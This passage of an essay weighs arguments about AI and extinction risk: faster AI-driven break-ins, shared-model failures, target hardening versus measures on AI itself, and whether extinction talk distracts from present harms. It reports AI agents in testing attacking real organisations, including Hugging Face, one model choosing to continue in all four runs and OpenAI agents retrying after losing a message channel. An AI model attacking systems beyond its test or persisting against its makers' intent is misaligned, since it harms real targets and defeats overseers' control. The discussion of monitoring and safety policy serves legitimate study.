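Malware could spread quickly before AI. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of those vulnerable to it, within ten minutes. But Slammer could only repeat the same attack. The agents at Hugging Face worked out their route as they went and still needed only hours, whereas the attackers in Ukraine may have spent months learning their targets' systems. The targets were too different for a close comparison, but together with AISI's tests, these cases are good evidence that AI speeds up the skilled part of a break-in. The claim that AI will shorten a nuclear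 crisis is mostly supposition, because no such crisis has yet involved AI on both sides.

AI also lets one operator do the work of many, as the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents showed. Criminals have used automatic scanners for decades, but a scanner can't adapt to a weakness it wasn't programmed to handle. Scale helps less with propaganda, because an AI can't make people read the extra articles it writes.

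When many organisations depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way. Faulty software already causes such failures, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. With AI, the shared fault could be one of judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 decided to carry on in all four runs in which it attacked a real company. Four runs are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with this concern. When Petrov judged the 1983 alarm to be false, another Soviet officer might have reported a real attack. Copies of one model would be much more likely than different officers to make the same judgement, whether right or wrong. No government is known to have made its nuclear warning system depend on a single model, so in that setting the danger is still hypothetical.

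Swoboda and colleagues also describe how AI could greatly increase the number of dangerous people by giving them expert knowledge. There is some evidence of this for malware, since anyone can download models that are only months behind the best at hacking. But it is much less clear how many attackers have succeeded only because of AI. The internet had a similar effect when it was new, and in 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian brought down several of the largest commercial websites. Nuclear weapons are different, because building one takes enriched uranium or plutonium as well as expert knowledge.

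The most important change AI might bring is an attacker with aims of its own. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the accidental break-ins to a guided missile that veered off course after humans had launched it. He is right that people started the tests and that nobody has shown malice. But OpenAI's agents tried again when they lost their first message channel, which a missile doesn't do after it misses. These incidents are direct evidence that AI systems can adapt, persist and, at least for the length of a test, pursue a goal their makers did not intend. It remains supposition that an AI would keep a hostile aim for years, hide it and escape human control.

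### Defending the targets

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that humans "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not AI caused the disaster. In the famine study by Xia and colleagues, a war with 4,400 warheads left more than twice as many people without food as one with 500 of the same size. Smaller arsenals would therefore save lives whether a war began with a forged warning, a mechanical fault or a president's decision.

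Vermeer's advice supports only part of the objection, though. He also favours investing in AI safety research, which he thinks is worthwhile even for people who doubt the extinction argument, because the same work would reduce lesser but more certain harms. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for defending the targets. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They write that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more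 than it is an internet risk".

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether its output will be used for harm. Someone planning a phishing attack, in which a fake message tricks a person into giving away a password, might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email. A salesperson might ask for the same things, and only the attacker knows when the requests are parts of an attack. A model would be useless if it refused all such requests, but agreeing to them would sometimes help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training.

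More generally, they would rather build the capacity to withstand and recover from harm (resilience) than limit who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation). The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and they expect the cost to keep falling. If nonproliferation left a few companies supplying everyone, one flaw in a popular model could expose every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows.

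*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up, applies the argument to current policy. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, but it was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so restricting models would gain a few months at most. It also notes that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of secure online banking and shopping.

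In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption, which they expect to soften AI's effect on jobs, gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before they can use a new tool. They also concede that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They propose paying for better defences, including AI-assisted testing and rewards for people who report flaws, but admit that governments have done little of this so far, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

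Their case is strong for ordinary hacking but weaker for the rest of the extinction question. Their 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover nuclear launch. They also think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea, and readers who disagree have less reason to accept their conclusions.

### Measures on AI itself

One reason to act on AI itself is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while the world has many thousands of utilities, hospitals and banks to protect. If OpenAI is even roughly right that its production set-up made its agents 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, one change by the developer protected every possible target. Defenders would need years to achieve as much by repairing each network separately.

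A list of targets to protect also has to be complete, because an adaptive attacker will look for whatever it leaves out. And some targets are hard to strengthen. A utility can replace its passwords, but it is much harder to give a president more than a few minutes to judge a missile warning, or to relieve the loneliness that might lead someone to trust a machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that hardening targets would also protect people against a misaligned AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out a collision. They also argue that companies would catch a dangerously literal-minded AI long before it had much power. If a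 robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

The 2026 break-ins count against part of this reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during testing. Neither restrictions on sales nor caution among customers would have helped. Better isolation, closer monitoring and a quicker decision to stop the test might have. These are all measures applied to AI, and they are fairly cheap and don't require a government to decide who may own a model.

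*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further, proposing that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications. It comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. A halt would address every pathway at once, including those nobody has thought of, which work on power grids or early-warning sensors cannot do. It would also delay the benefits of more advanced systems, and governments would need a way to catch a rival that cheated. Whether a halt is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely extinction is without one, which nobody knows how to estimate.

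### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics also argue that discussing extinction by AI does harm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, point out that governments pass a limited number of laws and that research money is finite. They argue that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, as well as from nuclear war and pandemics. They accept that AI could cause enormous loss of life, for example through an autonomous nuclear weapon, but think a flawed and fairly stupid system is more likely to do so than a superintelligent one.

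Critics also compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument could justify almost any sacrifice. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss, but the case for concern doesn't depend on doing so. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 8.2 billion people is equivalent to 8.2 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of spending but not every sacrifice. However, it is hard to know whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

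Biddle made the charge again in September 2026, complaining that the technology industry was absorbed in imaginary doomsdays while the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship received little attention. He has a point about priorities, since the Pentagon's use of chatbots is a problem that officials could start fixing today. But his claim that the incident could have led to human extinction goes too far, because even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave many millions of survivors. The incident also doesn't fit neatly into a strict division between present harms and future catastrophes, since it was a real error that could have been a first step towards war.

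Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument and find its causal claims poorly supported. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI companies. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Many academics and other people with no stake in the companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the debate was not limited to technology executives.

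*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. All participants then rated various dangers.

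The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and people still rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, and more likely to cause them, than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

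This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But the experiments measured opinions, and the charge is largely about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how the harm could arise in institutions. If a government defined AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, officials would automatically rank research on present harms lower and stop consulting the people who know most about them. Companies could then talk about safety while resisting rules that would affect their current products.

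Extinction warnings may also be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to also talk about nearer harms.

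Much of the work on present harms could also reduce the danger from a future AI. Brookings put present harms first in 2025, partly because AI progress seemed to have slowed, though the hacking tests of 2026 contradict that. But it also suggested that correcting the misaligned behaviour of today's models might help with more dangerous ones later. Preparing a hospital to work without its computers likewise protects patients from cyberattacks by criminals now and by a hostile AI if one ever appears.

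The conflict over open-weight models is real. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on releasing them could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have them, but acknowledge that wide release could make a superintelligence harder to control. A compromise wouldn't satisfy both aims, because nobody can take back a model once a company has released it for anyone to download.
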